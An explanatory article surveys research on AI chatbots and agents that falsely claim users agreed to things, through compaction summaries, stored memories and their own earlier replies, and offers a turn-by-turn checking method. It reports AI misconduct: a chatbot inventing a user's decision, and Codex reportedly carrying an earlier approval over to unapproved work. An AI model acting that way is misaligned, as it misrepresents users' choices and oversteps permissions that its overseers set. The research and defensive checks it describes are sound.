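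That chatbot is five years old and far weaker than today's, so its error rate can't be used to estimate theirs. There are only anecdotes about current models. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months. He also reported other users' impression that it tends to happen as a conversation nears the context window's limit. He suspects that people notice it only when the model claims to have permission to do something bad. A user would probably notice if the model published a draft full of typos, but a baker who gets a list of lease policies may never check what she wrote.

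## Summaries and stored memories that record agreements nobody made

When a conversation nears the context window's limit, the software usually compacts it, and the model may then have only a summary instead of the baker's actual words.

*Compaction*, documentation for model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical procedure. When the number of tokens in the input reaches a threshold, by default 90% of the context window, the software has a model summarize the conversation. The model's standard instructions are to include an overview of the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and any other context worth keeping. The software then replaces the earlier turns with the summary, but keeps the system's instructions and the original request word for word. If the input reaches the threshold again, the model summarizes only what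 has happened since the last summary.

Models often become less accurate as their input grows, so some products compact long before the context window is full. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

### The van conversation after compaction

Suppose the chatbot never wrote "since we've established", and the baker went on to discuss insurance, signs and delivery routes until the software compacted the conversation into a summary.

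| Subject | What the model could read before | What it can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The opening question | Whether to lease or buy a delivery van | The same words |
| Leasing | The suggestion that leasing may suit her, and her reply, "Perhaps, but I'd want to see the five-year costs first" | "User decided to lease" |
| The five-year costs | Her request, which the chatbot never answered | Nothing |
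| Insurance | Her question and a long comparison of policies | "Next step: get quotes for lease policies" |

Before compaction, the baker's "Perhaps, but" was in the model's input and would have contradicted a claim that she had decided to lease. After compaction, even a careful recheck of the input will only confirm it. The baker may still be able to scroll up to her message, since compaction changes only the model's input, but she may never see the summary and so has little reason to look.

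The summary can even pass for the user's own words. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Each time, the software inserted the model's summary under the user's role label.

### Instructions that ask for decisions

A summarizing model may record a decision nobody made partly because its instructions call for decisions. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 sets of summarizing instructions from widely used agent systems, in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. Of these, 18 call for the decisions made, 17 call for the remaining work, and 21 call for at least one of the two. The survey leaves out products that don't publish their instructions, such as Claude Code.

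OpenClaw, one of the systems surveyed, requires five headings in each summary: decisions, open tasks, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers such as file names. If a heading is missing, OpenClaw has the model write the summary again. A compulsory "Decisions" heading could lead the model to put something there even when nobody has decided anything, although Min and Chen didn't test this. OpenClaw also instructs the model to attribute each decision to whoever made it.

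To see what such summaries contain, Min and Chen had GPT-5.6 Luna perform 90 tasks, three times each, in a set of simulated apps called AppWorld. OpenClaw's method produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. A judge model, Jev, then estimated the probability that each entry contained information from a tool's output or the previous summary. Entries below 50% counted as unsupported.

| Heading | Entries | Unsupported |
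|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The figures for the last two headings overstate the problem. The judge didn't count the original task as a source, because the agent can still read it after compaction. An entry that faithfully repeats what the user asked for there counts as unsupported. OpenClaw always puts the task first under "pending user requests", so that line, repeated in 667 summaries, could account for nearly half of the entries under that heading.

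The judge also misses many real sources. Min and Chen checked it against 300 entries about decisions and open tasks, which other models had labelled under a written protocol. When the judge found a source, it was right 96.9% of the time, but it found a source for only 64.2% of the entries that had one. The shares in the table are therefore upper bounds, and probably well above the true shares. If the judge found sources at the same rate in this sample as under the two headings overall, it would have called about 44% of the entries unsupported, but its measured error rates imply that only about 16% were.

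Unsupported entries can still be correct. In the same sample, 90.6% of them were, compared with 92.2% of supported entries, since an agent can work out a sensible next step by itself. It could correctly conclude that leasing would suit a new shop even if nobody had said so, but the entry "User decided to lease" is true only if the user made that decision.

### Agents that follow the summary

The agent failed in 44 of the 270 runs. Min and Chen set aside nine of them because the official answer to the task was faulty, and had models trace the other 35 back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of the 35, that action carried out a specific summary entry. Tool outputs supported four of those entries, contradicted three and gave no support to the other 22. Some runs repeated the same kind of task, so they aren't independent evidence. When Min and Chen counted each failure pattern once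 per kind of task, the action carried out a summary entry in 15 of 19 cases.

In the most common pattern, found in 15 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the user's instruction. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending "the comma-separated movie list" as an open task. The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

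A case from a later experiment is closer to a false claim of agreement. A user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log marked each habit yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". Instead, the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, which the user had never made. In two of three runs, the agent deleted the line, even though the user's instruction was still in its input. In the third, the agent succeeded despite the same entry in the summary, so a bad entry makes failure more likely but does not guarantee it. The baker would be worse off than this user, because compaction removes her "Perhaps, but" from the input.

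### Deleting entries without a source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, adds a step after the model writes its summary. The software splits the summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages relevant to each one. It sends the entries and passages to the judge in one request, deletes the entries that score below 50%, and leaves the others unchanged. It has to repeat this at every compaction because the summarizing model keeps adding unsupported decisions and open tasks. Each summary had about four, and only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary, so most were new.

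They tested the method with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts.

| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Unsupported entries deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
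| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The gains over ordinary summaries range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, and the judge costs less than a fifth of a cent per task. The average success rate improved less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of the four settings and falling by one point in the fourth. When the summarizing model judged its own entries, however, the agent did worse than with ordinary summaries in three of the four settings.

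Each of these tasks had a single instruction that stayed in the input, so it was safe to delete entries that only restated it. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages would have to count as sources too, which Min and Chen haven't tested. Deleting "User decided to lease" also wouldn't restore the baker's request for the five-year costs. But the model would have no entry about her choice and might ask her, which would be an improvement.

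### Errors that leave no trace

Chen and colleagues describe three compaction failures from real runs of coding and web-browsing agents. In the first, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function "from everywhere", and the agent broke the program by following it. In the second, the agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson, and the agent then searched for the wrong person. In the third, the agent was checking three possible answers to a puzzle. The summary left out Tom, the correct answer, and the agent never returned to it.

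In the first case, the summary widened a limited choice, as the chatbot did when it told the baker that she had "ruled out ever buying". But about 90% of the failures they found were omissions, like the third. An omission can also lead to a false claim of agreement. If a summary keeps the suggestion of leasing but drops "Perhaps, but", the model may conclude that she accepted, even if every word in the summary is true.

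Such errors are hard to notice because the agent's later steps follow from the summary and look coherent. Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, lets the agent continue from the full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime, and the software repairs the summary if it is missing something those steps relied on. In tests with two open-weight models, this raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points over ordinary compaction.

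In July 2026 one Codex user reported that Codex had extended an earlier approval to work it didn't cover. The user had given Codex a long job and required it to ask for approval after each stage. By this account, Codex finished a stage, the software compacted the conversation into a summary, and Codex then applied the outcome of an earlier approval request to the new stage and carried on, although the user had written nothing in between. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether the summary was wrong or the model misread an accurate one.

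### Silence stored as a decision

Compaction affects one conversation, but stored memories can carry a mistake into later ones. In many memory systems, a model reads each conversation and writes short notes about the user. When the user returns, the software searches the notes and adds to the model's input any that seem relevant. A note that the baker chose a lease could turn up months later, in a conversation about replacing her oven.

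*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such systems store details that a user never confirmed. In its artificial conversations, the chatbot sometimes mentions a false detail about the user, who doesn't respond to it. On the shorter version of the test, five systems ignored between 45% and 81% of these details and stored the rest. Memobase ignored the most, but it also captured only 15% of the genuine information it should have stored, so its result doesn't clearly show that it can distinguish false details from genuine ones. Storing a false detail in this way treats the user's silence as acceptance, much as Hamblin's rule does, and the user may not know that it was stored.

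*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation even closer to the baker's. In one of its seven kinds of test case, the assistant proposes a lasting choice, and the user neither accepts nor repeats it. The test checks whether the memory system stores the proposal as the user's decision. Two other kinds check whether the system stores an outsider's report as a fact about the user, or an option found by a tool as the user's intention.

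Zhan and colleagues combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of the notes gave a statement more authority than its source justified. The other combination avoided this error only because it stored none of the statements. On average, the systems overstated the authority of 17.8% of the statements, stored 8.2% with their original authority and left out the other 74%. They therefore overstated the authority of about two-thirds of the statements they stored. These averages cover all seven kinds of case, so the rate for unaccepted suggestions may differ.

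### Invented notes and lost hedges

Some notes go beyond anything in the conversation. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types. A fabricated note has no basis in what was said, such as "User is a senior PM at Google" when nobody has mentioned the user's job. An unjustified inference starts from something the user did say, as when "I've been stressed at work lately" becomes "User has anxiety disorder". These inferences resemble the guesses that models made about users in MirageBench, except that they remain in stored memory.

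Ha and colleagues also looked at cases where a model with a memory system answered a question even though the conversation didn't contain enough information to answer it. They traced 97.7% of these errors to the writing of notes rather than their later retrieval or use. That figure is probably too high, because their judge model checked the stored notes first and attributed the error to the writing stage if any note, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have prompted the answer.

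A note can also mislead by losing a single word. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines what happens to hedges, words such as "probably" that show a speaker's uncertainty. In the simplest case, which involves no attempt to deceive, someone mentions early in a session that Alice is an administrator of a computer system, and the conversation moves on. But Alice now has permission only to view files. Kwon gave such sessions to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and had an agent use their notes to decide whether to grant Alice's requests.

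When the change came up in the session, both products updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products stored an unqualified statement that Alice "was promoted to admin and is handling deploys". The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each condition had only four sessions, but the situation is ordinary. For example, the baker might say "I'll probably lease" in one conversation and buy her cousin's van a week later without telling the chatbot.

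Kwon next put different wordings of the false claim directly into the input of five models. When the input stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, each model wrongly granted 81% of requests, though that figure depends on the mix of requests in the test. Attributing the claim to a user substantially lowered the rate for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which granted 47%. Adding "probably" reduced wrong grants to zero for the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. But "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

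Phrasing therefore mattered more than source. This is a problem for notes about agreement, because "the assistant suggested leasing" and "the user chose leasing" can sound equally confident, and only the source separates a proposal from a decision. Zhan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested what agents do with such notes. In 50.3% of cases where a note omitted its source, agents took an action that only the user's own statement would have justified. They still did so in 40.5% of cases where the note included its source.

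### Warnings and second sources

Kwon found that warning labels are an unreliable remedy. In one access test, adding a remark that the information was unverified cut wrong grants of access from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Claude Haiku, but left them at 77% for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. Kwon attributes this to the label sitting beside a statement that still sounds certain, so a model can use the statement and ignore the label. The exact wording may also matter, since "recorded but never verified" brought wrong grants to almost zero for every model in the comparison of phrasings.

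Kwon then told the agent not to trust its memory and to pass on any decision that depended on it. This prevented the wrong grants, but the agent also passed on every request when the notes were correct. The note was its only evidence about Alice's access, so it had no basis for a decision once it was told to distrust the note. A chatbot with the same instruction would keep asking the baker about choices she really had made.

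A second source solved this problem. When Kwon added a directory of Alice's current access, all three models tested decided every request correctly and passed none on. They followed the directory even without a warning about the memory. The directory was always right by design, so the result doesn't show what happens when the directory is out of date too. The natural second source for a claim about what a user agreed to is the original conversation, if the software has kept it.

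Better note-taking also helped. When Kwon told the memory-writing model to keep the speaker's hedges, wrong grants based on hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent could still act on firm statements. Zhan and colleagues instead added a label showing whether the user had authorized the stored information. With accurate labels, unjustified actions fell from 50.3% to 5.8%. These labels worked better than Kwon's warning, perhaps partly because most of the models were newer. In a test of the whole process, with a model assigning the labels, unjustified actions fell from 16.9% to zero. But labels apply only to stored information, so they couldn't restore the baker's request for the five-year costs if the note-taker had left it out.

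## What an unearned premise does to later reasoning

When the chatbot first told the baker that leasing may suit her, it still had to support that suggestion. She had said she wanted to see the five-year costs, and she didn't have to justify holding off until she saw them. By saying "Since we've established that leasing is the better choice," the chatbot shifts the burden of proof to her. If she still has doubts, she now has to give a reason against leasing, and the best place to find one is in the five-year costs, which the chatbot never gave her.

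The claim also changes what will pass as an answer. Suppose she asks why she needs a policy that covers the van's full value. "Because you're leasing, and the leasing company will insist on it" now sounds complete, because leasing is a settled point under Hamblin's rules and can serve as a reason. Before the claim, the same answer would have raised the question of whether she should lease at all.

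Later advice can then seem to support the premise it is based on. The chatbot might suggest removable signs, because a leased van has to go back unmarked, and delivery routes that stay under the lease's mileage limit. Neither suggestion is evidence that leasing is better, but the baker now has a plan that assumes a lease, and she will have to redo most of it if she decides to buy.

The chatbot could have introduced the same list of policies with "If you lease, you will need..." She could then have reasoned from that assumption for as long as she liked and still asked for the costs.

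### The arithmetic

Suppose the probability that leasing is best for the baker is 0.5. The chatbot concludes that the first insurer on its list is the right one for her. If leasing is best, that conclusion has a probability of 0.9. If it isn't, the same insurer might still suit her, with a probability of 0.2. The conclusion's overall probability is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

A chatbot that treats leasing as settled drops the second half of the sum, so its confidence in the conclusion rises from 0.55 to 0.9 without any new information about vans or insurers.

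More generally, if the premise has probability *p*, and the conclusion has probability *a* when the premise is true and *b* when it is false, treating the premise as certain overstates the conclusion's probability by (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). The overstatement grows as the premise becomes less likely and as the conclusion depends more on it. "You'll need insurance" is true whether she leases or buys, so *a* and *b* are equal and the false claim causes no overstatement.

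Relying on several unearned premises can also raise the chance that at least one is wrong. Suppose the chatbot has decided that she should lease, take a three-year term and go electric, and each decision has a 0.7 probability of being right. If they are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so at least one is probably wrong. Advice that relies on all three still treats them as certain. Real choices are seldom independent. For example, a three-year term makes little sense unless she leases. Depending on how the three are related, the probability that all of them are right could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

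Certainty also keeps later evidence from changing the premise. Suppose the five-year costs arrive, and such figures are twice as likely if buying is better than if leasing is. Someone who started at 0.5 should now put leasing at one third, which lowers the insurance conclusion to about 0.43, but someone who started at 1 stays there because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, can't change a certainty. In a conversation, either party can still reopen a settled point, but one of them has to think of doing so, and a chatbot that believes the decision has been made has no reason to look up the costs.

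Nobody appears to have measured whether models reason this way after a false claim of agreement, but there is evidence from similar cases. When people had to explain answers that had been altered, their attitudes were still shifted a week later. Agents have failed tasks by following summary entries that had no source. Other researchers have studied how models handle their own earlier guesses and answers, and false statements from users and tools.

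### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions, such as maths problems and requests for code, that had been cut into pieces. When a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message, the models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. When they received all the pieces in a single list, they kept 95% of their whole-instruction score, so cutting up the instructions had lost little information.

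Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to models guessing before they had the facts. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 when the model first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so part of the gap may come from differences between the problems. But the programs that models eventually got right were 27% longer than those they wrote from complete instructions, which suggests they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

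The researchers also tried repeating the user's requirements to two of the models. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the requirements reached the model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
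| One piece per message, then the full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message contains the same list in the second and last rows, and only the conversation before it differs. That conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 18. Clearly restating what the user wants therefore helps, but it doesn't fully undo the effect of the earlier conversation.

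These models were treating their own guesses as fixed. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies make a model mix up the user's requirements with ones from its own earlier text. The same mix-up could also produce false claims such as "the three-year term you asked for". But they scored final answers and didn't look for claims about what the user had accepted.

### Taking the model's own words away

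The earlier conversation contains both the user's messages and the model's, so the table can't show which caused the harm. To separate the two, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations of the same kind, kept every user message, and replaced all the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its last reply again.

On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, this edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) into failures. Some of these changes were probably chance, because even the strongest edits didn't always have the same effect when the researchers repeated them. Across all tasks and models, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit helped a great deal when the model had to choose which software functions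 to call, but it hurt when the model was writing code, presumably because earlier code is useful. Filler of the same length as the original replies worked as well as the single word, so the benefit didn't come simply from a shorter input.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Among the 157 with a right or wrong outcome, 48.4% contained a reply whose removal alone turned failure into success. The age of the reply made almost no difference. If the same holds for false claims of agreement, the baker can't assume that "we've established" will lose its influence as the conversation continues.

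The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, both much newer than those in the 2025 study. They still did worse when instructions arrived in pieces, though Luna's score fell by 13.7 points, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o.

Both experiments used artificial conversations in which every message mattered to the final answer. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, and found that 36.4% of users' later messages could stand alone. If the baker next asks about flour prices, the false premise about leasing is irrelevant.

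A judge model also searched 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for errors carried over from earlier replies, and found them in 14.3%. In the most common type, which Huang and colleagues call intent override, the model follows an assumption or plan from its own earlier reply and misses what the user has just said. This is close to the baker's case. In an example of a related type, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for another. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the old one, which introduced a bug.

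When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. This was to be expected, because the judge was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, and the replacement left none to carry over. The result still shows that the meaning of the earlier replies matters, not only their length. In one retest, GPT-5.2 apologized for the random filler as if it had written it.

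### Silence taken for a yes

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation for the drop that Laban and colleagues found. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable way to be helpful and that the trouble starts with the next message, when the simulated user adds another piece of information without saying the guess was wrong. The user means this as a correction, but the model often takes it as confirmation.

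Of the explanations for these failures, this one most resembles a false claim of agreement. The baker did something similar when she answered a suggestion with "Perhaps, but" and moved on to insurance. A model that reads her change of subject as approval can then reason as if she had agreed to the suggestion, even if it never writes "since we've established".

Liu and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes only that to the model doing the task. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations. One rule is to assume that users aren't satisfied with the previous solution unless they explicitly approved it, which is the opposite of Hamblin's rule about unchallenged assertions. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with complete instructions, 48.5% when they arrived in pieces, and 72.6%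 when they arrived in pieces and the mediator rewrote them.

The improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. The mediator states what the user wants, but it also hides the model's earlier replies, and results from Li and colleagues suggest that removing those replies can help by itself. Another of the mediator's rules is to collect details only from the user and ignore what the model said.

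Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. That may be true of real users, who leave things out, but in these tests the user's messages together contain all of that information. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 in the 2025 study when it received those messages as a plain list, compared with 73.9 with the mediator on nearly the same tasks.

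### Holding to a visible answer

After a chatbot writes "leasing is the better choice", those words are part of the input for every later reply. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested how showing a model its earlier answer affects its final one. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then asked for a final answer, sometimes showing the model its first answer and sometimes hiding it. Most of the time they also gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, with a stated accuracy.

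The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When it could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence was on average 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This overconfidence is the closest measured equivalent to the jump from 0.55 to 0.9 in the arithmetic above, because the model received no new information between the two questions. Other models, including GPT-4o, were also less likely to change answers they could see.

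In the same experiment, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when the advice contradicted an answer it could see. After adjusting for the boost in confidence from seeing its own answer, the researchers calculated that the advice lowered Gemma's confidence about twice as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Without that adjustment, its confidence ended slightly too high. In a separate task, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers planted the wrong choice as its earlier answer. It dropped the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but a correct one only 8.8% of the time. So the model was checking its earlier answer against the question, at least when the check was easy.

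This suggests that the baker could change the chatbot's next reply by saying "No, we haven't established that," although in the Nancy B. exchange a model accepted a correction in words and ignored it in substance. If she says nothing, the chatbot has no such prompt to reconsider. It is also much harder to check whether leasing suits a small bakery than whether a number is even. The chatbot could easily check whether she agreed that it does, but the study didn't test whether models make that kind of check unasked.

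### How far errors travel

An error in the record doesn't always spread. For *HALLUHARD* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues held three-turn conversations with a range of models about law, research, medicine and coding. In law, research and medicine, where the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, the share of unsupported claims rose from turn to turn. The researchers suggest that models were building on their own mistakes.

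Their count of repeated errors gives that explanation only modest support. Among seven models answering research questions, 3.7% to 20.5% of the false references from the first turn appeared again later. In coding, errors became less common as the conversation went on, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions that narrowed the task, such as a request to fix one function. A false reference is a mistake about the world, not about the conversation, but these rates are a reason not to assume that every false "as we agreed" will shape the rest of a conversation.

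*Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, examines how unsupported premises build up over 12 turns. The pilot, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used nine invented users, each in three conversations: one with periodic prompts meant to keep the model grounded, one with a safety instruction given once, and one with neither. Judge models scored how far the chatbot endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

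The periodic prompts lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. They did no better than the single instruction, and the confidence interval for the difference was −0.20 to 0.18, so any advantage among these nine users was probably small. The judges didn't see the prompts, but the chatbots' style gave them some clue to each conversation's condition. The premises came from the user, so the pilot measured something closer to sycophancy than to a chatbot attributing its own view to the user.

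### Right results from wrong steps

A false premise can also change an agent's actions without changing how its finished work looks. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models about 200 tasks that required several rounds of calls to software functions. In some runs, the user's message included an added sentence that wrongly suggested a particular function. In others, a function's output included a misleading policy note. They counted how often the model called the suggested function in the same turn.

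Models did so in 36.3% of cases when the user sounded confident, 27.7% when the user hedged, and 27.8% for the policy notes, which were always confident. "Since we've established" contains no hedge, so the figure for confident users is more relevant. But the test sentences were about which function to use, not what anyone had agreed, and they came from the user or a tool, whereas the baker's chatbot made up its premise itself.

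The benchmark measures success by the final state of the simulated system. When a model succeeded both with and without a policy note, it still called the wrongly suggested function in 14.5% of the runs with the note. An agent working for the baker might send her business details to three leasing companies, and then produce an excellent comparison of vans to buy after she objects. Anyone who looked only at the comparison would rate the work a success.

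### Models that recover

Training can remove much of the weakness that Laban and colleagues found, at least when the user eventually supplies all the facts. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method in which models teach themselves to handle instructions that arrive in pieces. On maths problems, the trained models regained 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost, and the method also worked on other kinds of task with little adaptation. However, the smallest model became worse at handling complete instructions after training.

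*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports tests of systems that look up documents before they answer. Most did worse when a question was spread over several messages, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. For some types of lookup, combining the conversation into one question removed the loss completely.

Laban and colleagues recommend a version of this to ordinary users, who can ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they've told it and then paste the result into a new conversation. In the experiments, a model drafted the pieces of each instruction, but the researchers reviewed and corrected them where necessary, so the combined list was accurate. The baker would rely on the chatbot to write her list. If it begins "You have decided to lease a van", the new conversation will start with the same false premise, now in a message she sent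 herself.

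## How to check a claim of agreement against earlier turns

If the chatbot's list begins "You have decided to lease a van", the baker can catch the mistake before she pastes the list anywhere, because her own messages are still on the screen. She looks for anything she wrote that could count as that decision and judges whether it does, which requires no knowledge of vans.

### A test for straw men

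Philosophers of argument have a test for the straw man, which is similar to a false claim of agreement. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) gives nine steps for deciding whether a critic has attacked a position the other person really holds. In these steps, P1 is the position the critic attributes to that person, and P2 is the position the person actually took.

1. Identify P1.
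2. Work out whether the critic treats P1 as the person's conclusion, as one of their premises, or as the link between the two.
3. Search for the person's original words.
4. If there are none to hand, the critic has to find some.
5. If the critic can't, the attack fails.
6. If there are some, compare P1 with P2.
7. Try to derive P1 from the text that contains P2.
8. If the two aren't close enough, the critic has committed a straw man.
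9. If they are close enough, the critic hasn't.

In their earlier paper, Walton and Macagno observed that a quotation usually stands until the person quoted shows that it is wrong. Steps 4 and 5 reverse that burden, so the chatbot has to produce the message in which the baker agreed. She doesn't have to search the whole conversation to show that no such message exists.

Step 7 causes the most trouble. In 1999 Al Gore said that in Congress he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", and his opponents reported that he claimed to have invented it. Walton and Macagno find arguments on both sides. One could say Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb, although he didn't create it. But if Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening the arbitration court at The Hague, it seems fair to say that he opened it. They side with Gore because he was listing his political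 initiatives, and because anyone who picks the less obvious reading of an ambiguous remark should justify that choice. They also treat every verdict as provisional, since someone may later offer a better reading.

One recommended way to lay out the evidence is a table like the one the historian A. J. P. Taylor published in 1961 after a hostile review by Hugh Trevor-Roper. In eleven rows, Taylor set Trevor-Roper's versions of Taylor's views beside the matching passages from Taylor's book. Trevor-Roper replied that a summary draws on many passages, so nobody can test it against just one. He had a point, and it applies to conversations too. An agreement often takes two messages, an offer and a "yes", and the "yes" alone doesn't show what the person accepted.

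### Six steps for a conversation

The straw man test applies once someone has spotted an attack. But a chatbot usually mentions an agreement in passing, to support its own advice, and users change their minds during a conversation. The version below allows for both passing mentions and changes of mind.

1. Find the phrases that refer back. Some are obvious, such as "as we agreed". Others have no such marker, such as "given your decision", "the lease you chose" or "now that the van is sorted".
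2. Restate each one as a full sentence that says who accepted what, and whether they mentioned, proposed, conceded or decided it.
3. Retrieve the turns that could support that sentence, with the name of whoever wrote each. Only turns before the claim count.
4. Judge whether those turns support the sentence at the strength it states. A proposal doesn't support a concession, and a concession doesn't support a decision.
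5. Look for a withdrawal between the supporting turn and the claim.
6. Give a verdict and quote the turn behind it.

A claim of agreement is "supported" if the person said to have agreed accepted the point as strongly as claimed and hadn't withdrawn that agreement. It is "overstated" if the turns support only a weaker version, "unsupported" if none of that person's turns bear on the point, and "contradicted" if a turn shows otherwise.

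In the van conversation, the phrase found in step 1 is "Since we've established that leasing is the better choice". This claims that the baker and the chatbot both accepted that leasing is better than buying. Three earlier turns could support it: her opening question, the chatbot's remark that leasing may suit her, and her reply, "Perhaps, but I'd want to see the five-year costs first". Her question doesn't commit her to either option. The chatbot's remark is only a proposal, and it is weaker than the claim. In her reply, she concedes at most that the proposal might be right, and she sets a condition that nobody has met. She never accepted the claim, so she had nothing to withdraw. The verdict is "overstated", with her reply as the quotation. Someone might prefer "contradicted", since she left the matter open by asking for figures first, but the correction would be the same.

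The other versions of the conversation produce the other verdicts.

| What the chatbot writes | Restated | Nearest earlier turn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since you're leasing for a year..." | The baker decided on a one-year lease | The baker: "I'll lease for a year, until I know how many deliveries I have" | Supported |
| "Since you've ruled out ever buying..." | The baker decided never to buy | The same message | Contradicted |
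| "For the three-year term you asked for..." | The baker requested three years | The chatbot's own recommendation | Unsupported |
| "As we agreed, you're going electric" | Both accepted an electric van | None | Unsupported |
| "Given your decision to lease..." | The baker has decided to lease | The baker: "Hold off on that, my cousin may sell me his van" | Contradicted |

The time limit in step 3 is easy to break, because a checker usually receives the whole transcript at once. Suppose the baker sees the costs a week later and writes, "Fine, leasing it is." After that, the chatbot can say she chose to lease, but its original "we've established" was still false when it wrote it. If later turns counted, a false claim could also pass the check because of an agreement it had helped cause.

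Engineers have written similar rules into other checking systems. For *CharDuplex* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a voice model trained on invented conversations, a second model checks each conversation before training. Its instructions require facts about the user to come from the user, forbid using later dialogue to justify an earlier claim, and distinguish between proposed, pending, confirmed and completed actions. The instructions in *CLUE* (2026), on interpreting social context, require every piece of evidence to be an exact quotation from a single turn and include the rule "A question is not confirmation; an offer is not a completed action." *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a test of long interactive stories, has a model mark each plot commitment as satisfied or pending. Ambiguous evidence counts as pending, which is a sensible default for the baker's "Perhaps".

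The checker also needs the original messages, because the model wrote the summary. A summary line such as "User decided to lease" can't serve as evidence of what the user wrote, though deleting unsupported entries from a summary can help an agent.

### Checking statements against documents

Researchers first developed this kind of checking for chatbots that answer from documents. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Given a source *P*, a statement *s* meets the standard if a reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*".

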